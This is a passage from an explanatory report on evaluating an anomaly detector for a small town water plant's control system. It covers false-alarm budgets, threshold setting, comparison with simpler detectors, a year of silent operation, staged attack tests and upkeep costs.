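The false-alarm budget depends on how much time staff have to investigate. If each alarm takes 90 minutes, one false alarm a week takes up 78 hours a year, and one a day takes up 548. In *Twenty Years and Counting—Where are they?*, Eggers and Anderson (2023) advise developers of detectors for nuclear plants to ask whether existing staff could respond to the expected number of alerts. They calculate that a false-positive rate of 2% on one-second data means 1,728 false alarms a day.

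The town plant sets a limit of one false alarm a week. A detector that makes one decision per second makes 604,800 a week, so if every decision were independent, it could wrongly flag about 1.7 normal samples per million. The 0.1% rate in Blakely's test is about 600 times higher.

Grouping changes the sum. If false alerts come in unbroken runs and the plant counts each run as one alarm, the detector may flag more samples for the same number of interruptions. Running several detectors has the opposite effect, because they share the budget:

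allowed false-positive rate = (false alarms per week × average run length) / (decisions per week × number of detectors)

The last column of the next table converts each rate into a threshold, assuming that normal readings follow a bell curve and that the detector alerts on deviations in either direction.

| | Allowed false positives per million decisions | Threshold in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
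| A rate of 0.1% | 1,000 | 3.3 |
| One false alarm a week, no grouping | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| One a week, runs of 60 seconds count as one | 99 | 3.9 |
| The same, with 20 detectors | 5 | 4.6 |

The number of false alerts depends on how many decisions a detector makes as well as on its false-positive rate. One of Blakely's neural networks produced about one score for every 20 from detectors that judged each sample, so at the same false-positive rate it would raise far fewer false alerts.

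*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) makes the same conversion for 100,000 sensor channels in space. Allowing one false alert every ten days requires a threshold of about 6.8 standard deviations, which can make slowly developing faults hard to detect. The paper recommends combining fixed limits for immediate dangers with rules about how long an abnormality lasts. The town plant could require an abnormality to last a minute before raising an alarm, which would use up one of the ten minutes before the deadline.

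Real measurements seldom follow a bell curve far from the average, so the plant should set the threshold from its own data. It could run the trained detector on eight weeks of normal operation recorded after the training data, then list the highest separate peaks in the detector's score. If the threshold is set at the fourth-highest peak, only three peaks would have caused false alarms. Assuming future peaks arrive independently and under the same conditions, the long-run false alarm rate is below 0.97 a week with 95% confidence. A threshold that eight peaks exceed would match the budget of one false alarm a week over the test period, but the long-run rate could still be nearly two a week.

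*Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of detectors that trace activity on computers, warns that setting a threshold on harmless data does not guarantee a stable false-alarm workload. The plant therefore has to count false alarms again during silent operation.

Grouping also understates long false alarms, because a detector that stays in alarm all day counts as raising only one. *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection* (Ozbek, El-Khatib and Yang, 2026) therefore also reports the share of time outside attacks that the detector spends in alarm. The town plant limits this share to 0.1%, or about ten minutes a week.

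### Comparing the detector with simpler ones

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* recommends comparing a learned detector with simple models and with methods that don't learn at all. The town plant compares its detector with its existing limit alarms, PCA, and a volume balance that an engineer can write in an afternoon. The balance checks that the stored volume changes by the inflow minus the outflow, so it raises an alarm if the meters show 20 cubic metres an hour more coming in than going out while the reported level stays constant. A learned detector that finds no more than this rule isn't worth its extra complexity.

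Limit alarms set a low bar. Blakely's flagged few manipulated samples and covered only sensors, so it could not notice a manipulated valve command.

The plant splits the same data by time for all four candidates. It trains those that need training on January to August, sets every candidate's thresholds on September and October, and compares all four on November and December at the same false-alarm budget. The limit alarms and the volume balance need no training. Arp and colleagues recommend this kind of separation to keep the test data from influencing the settings.

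The plant also withholds whole types of simulated attack until the final comparison. This matters most for supervised detectors, which Kus and colleagues found can miss nearly all attacks of a withheld type. It also matters for one-class detectors if the supplier uses example attacks to choose their settings.

A subtler error arises when normal data and attacks come from separate recordings. If the plant recorded normal operation in winter and staged its attacks in summer, a detector could score well by telling the seasons apart instead of detecting attacks. Ozbek and colleagues measured this effect in a simulation using AUC, the chance that a random attack period gets a higher abnormality score than a random normal one, where 0.5 is guessing. They kept the attacks equally visible throughout, but adding differences between the recordings raised AUC from 0.760 to 0.983. When they took the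 normal periods from the same recording as the attacks, AUC stayed at about 0.76.

They found the same problem in ProvICS, a testbed dataset with records from computers, a PLC, the network and a simulated chemical reactor. Data from the computers and the network distinguished the attack recording from the normal one even before the first attack. For detectors that combined these sources, AUC was up to 0.54 lower when the normal periods came from the attack recording instead of the normal one. Process data then became the strongest single source. After-effects of the attacks may explain part of the drop, because they can make supposedly normal periods in the attack recording look abnormal. The differences were smaller on HAI.

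The remedy takes little extra work. Whenever the town plant stages attacks, it also records several quiet hours before and after them for comparison. It can then create 199 random schedules by shifting the attack labels to random times while keeping the detector's scores unchanged. Chance alone would make the average score during the real attacks higher than under all 199 random schedules about once in 200 tries.

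The comparison should also run on the computer that the plant will use. Apruzzese, Laskov and Schneider (2023), in *Pragmatic Assessment of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, argue that a detector's value depends on practical factors, such as hardware, that research papers often neglect. They reassessed existing methods with hundreds of configurations, in several adversarial scenarios and on four hardware platforms, and checked their claims in a study with security practitioners. Testing this way for the town plant would expose a detector that cannot make one decision a second, or one that works only with particular settings.

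### A year of silent operation

During the silent year, the detector receives copies of network traffic through a spare port on a switch, so it sends nothing to the controllers. For *Securing Manufacturing Industrial Control Systems*, McCarthy, Powell and colleagues (2020) connected commercial monitoring products this way in a laboratory at NIST. Users record a baseline of traffic that they assume is normal, and the products compare later traffic with it. Before accepting a baseline, the town plant should check it against maintenance logs and records of remote access.

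An engineer reviews the alerts once a week and notes the cause of each. An alert that looks like a real intrusion goes to the operators at once, even though the detector is still being tested.

The trial lasts a year because a few quiet weeks would cover too few operating conditions. Eggers and Anderson note that start-ups, shutdowns and planned changes in output alter process data. The town plant flushes its filters every few days, cleans the tank once a year and pumps far more water in July than in January. The training data may lack some of these conditions, just as the data from the Swedish paper factory lacked part of a longer cycle. Staff can schedule some events, such as a restart, for the first month, but they have to wait for others, such as a dry summer.

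The plant should report false alarms separately for each kind of operation. Six false alarms during one restart would barely change the yearly average, yet they would come when the operators were busiest. Even after a full year, the false-alarm rate for rare operations remains uncertain. If the detector raises no false alarms during two restarts, the chance of one at the next restart could still be as high as 78%, by the same 95% bound as before. Switching the detector off during restarts would avoid these alarms but give an intruder a predictable gap in detection.

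### Simulated and staged attacks

A silent year shows almost nothing about recall, so the plant has to create attacks. The easiest way is to add false values to recorded data, as Blakely did, and to link each attack to a harm from the first step. The town plant could start the same false level reading at 1,000 different points in the recording to learn at what times of day the detector responds too slowly.

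Recorded data can't show how the controller would react. The plant therefore repeats some of the attacks on a spare PLC connected to a simulated tank, and a few on the real equipment during a shutdown. If the detector misses attacks on the spare PLC that it caught in the recording, the plant has little reason to trust its results on the 1,000 simulated attacks.

Supporting a claim that the detector catches at least 90% of such attacks within ten minutes takes 29 tests without a miss, or 46 with one, the same as for SIL 1. If each attack and reset takes half an hour, 46 tests take 23 hours. The tests have to differ in method, timing and starting level to count as separate.

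Tests should start with simple attacks. Eggers and Anderson criticise researchers for concentrating on elaborate, stealthy attacks, which are less likely to succeed, while tools still have trouble with basic ones. McCarthy and colleagues list useful basic tests, including an unknown device on the network, an unauthorised change to a PLC's program, undefined Modbus function codes and abnormal process values. Some of these require a detector that monitors network data, so running the tests would also show the town plant what its process detector can't detect.

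Testers need a rule for scoring long alarms. Suppose they stage five attacks in three hours and the detector stays in alarm throughout. If any overlap between an alarm and an attack counts as a detection, the detector caught all five. Ozbek and colleagues match each alarm with at most one attack, so the detector scores one out of five. They describe this rule as deliberately strict and not suitable for every purpose, since one continuous alarm may be the right response to a persistent intruder. Reporting both scores lets readers see when a detector does well only because it stays in alarm.

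In the last tests, people who did not build or choose the detector should try to attack the plant without being detected. Arp and colleagues recommend assuming that an attacker knows how the system works and looks for its weaknesses, so these testers should receive its documentation and thresholds. They should look for the greatest harm they can do without raising an alarm. Suppose the detector ignores discrepancies of up to 2 cubic metres an hour in a tank's volume balance. An intruder could make the reported volume fall behind the true volume at that rate and fill the tank's 10 cubic metres of free space in five hours. An operator who reads a mechanical gauge on the tank every four hours would notice in time.

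### Rules for change

A pass applies only to the detector and plant tested, and only for a limited time. Viegas, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Paraná in Brazil, examined ten years of real network traffic and found that changes in traffic behaviour can raise errors above the level measured in testing. The town plant therefore lists in advance the events that require new tests, such as a changed setpoint, a new pump, new PLC software or a new version of the detector.

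A rise in false alarms should also trigger a review, but the plant needs to allow for chance. If the true rate is one a week, a four-week period will have four false alarms on average and nine or more only about 2% of the time, so nine in four weeks is a reasonable trigger. Too few alarms are also a warning sign, because a broken detector raises none. To check for this, staff feed a recorded attack to the detector once a week and confirm that an alert reaches the operator.

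PETRAS recommends periodic reassessment against baselines and a written record of every model update. It also suggests training on fresh field data where feasible, to keep up with changes in the process. Following that advice without further checks is risky, because intruders can exploit retraining. In the town plant, the detector never retrains automatically. A process engineer and the person responsible for security must both approve the new data, and the new model must pass the same simulated-attack tests as the old one. It must also pass a comparison with the first accepted model, because comparing it only with last month's would miss a slow drift.

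The plant keeps the previous model, its settings and its threshold on storage disconnected from the network, and staff practise restoring them. If the detector fails altogether, a float switch wired directly to the inlet valve still closes the valve when the water gets too high, and operators continue their rounds. This step would reveal whether the plant has come to depend on the detector without staff noticing.

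### The results on one page

The plant can then put everything an outsider needs to judge the detector on one page. The entries here are invented.

| Item | Town plant |
|---|---|
| Version and settings | version 3.1, fixed before testing |
| Role | alerts the operator; cannot act on the plant |
| Harm and deadline | tank overflow; alert within 10 minutes |
| Not covered | chlorine overdose; level and flow readings falsified consistently |
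| Data | training January to August, threshold September and October, comparison November and December |
| False-alarm budget | one a week, with alerts less than 10 minutes apart counted as one; at most 0.1% of normal time in alarm |
| Silent operation | 31 false alarms in 52 weeks, six of them in one restart |
| Conditions missing from the year | drought, flood, replacement of the main pump |
| Staged attacks caught in time | 45 of 46; the other alert came after 13 minutes |
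| Attack types withheld from tuning | 22 of 23 attacks caught in time |
| Best simple alternative | volume balance: 38 of 46 caught in time, 12 false alarms in 52 weeks |
| Greatest harm without an alarm | overflow after five hours |
| New tests required after | changes to setpoints, pumps, PLC software or the detector; nine false alarms in four weeks |
| Approval and way back | process engineer and security officer; previous model restored within an hour |
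| Protection without the detector | float switch, mechanical gauge, rounds every four hours |

The learned detector caught seven more attacks than the volume balance but raised 19 more false alarms in a year, which added about 29 hours of work. A plant with a drain under the tank might prefer the simpler volume balance, while one with electrical equipment there might not.

Researchers without a plant could fill in much of the same page. Kampourakis and colleagues ask them to report detection delay, false alarms per unit of time and the number of alerts per event, with thresholds set on separate data. Even respected work often lacks such basics. Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common faults and found at least three in every paper. At least 73% had, fully or partly, the fault of training on information that would not be available in practice. Of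 the 49 authors who answered a follow-up survey, 92% agreed that security papers often test only in the laboratory.

### What the plan costs

A rough estimate for the town plant shows where the time goes.

| Step | Hours of work |
|---|---|
| Harms and deadlines | 16 |
| False-alarm budget | 8 |
| Comparison with simpler detectors | 80 |
| Silent year: weekly review, and up to 52 false alarms | 130 |
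| Simulated and staged attacks | 120 |
| Rules for change | 24 |
| Total | 378 |

In total, the plan takes about a fifth of one person's working year, and a utility with four operators may reasonably object that it can't spare this time before the detector has caught anything. But skipping the tests can take more time. A 0.1% false-positive rate can cause about 525 false alarms a year, and investigating them would take nearly 790 hours every year, twice as long as the whole plan.

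Small utilities can save time by sharing a test rig, a team of attackers and a comparison of candidate detectors. If ten plants did this, each plant's share of the 200 hours for those two steps would be 20 hours, and its total would fall to 198. Each plant would still have to work out its own deadlines and run its own silent trial. A shared rig is good for rejecting weak detectors, but Blakely's results suggest that the detection rates measured on it won't hold at every plant.

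Suppliers could provide part of the evidence, since they can spread the cost over many customers. A utility should accept their results only if they cover the version and settings it would use, and include weekly false-alarm counts from similar plants and a list of every attack tried. It could also make payment depend on a silent trial. The NIST demonstration shows why these conditions matter. McCarthy and colleagues report that products from four companies together detected 16 classes of anomaly and that each performed as expected, but they say the products can't be usefully compared because they faced different scenarios.

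According to Eggers and Anderson, installing a detector on a nuclear plant's business network, where it reads a copy of the process data, involves much simpler procedures than installing one on the plant network. However, an intruder in the business network might reach the detector before reaching the plant.

A simpler detector, such as a volume balance, is probably better for many small utilities. An engineer can work out from the plant's drawings which operations would upset the balance, so the silent trial can be shorter. Operators can also understand its alerts without calling a specialist. The town plant could start with the balance and buy a learned detector later if staged attacks show that the balance misses something important. A utility with too few staff to investigate one alarm a week would gain more from a float switch and a mechanical gauge than from any detector.
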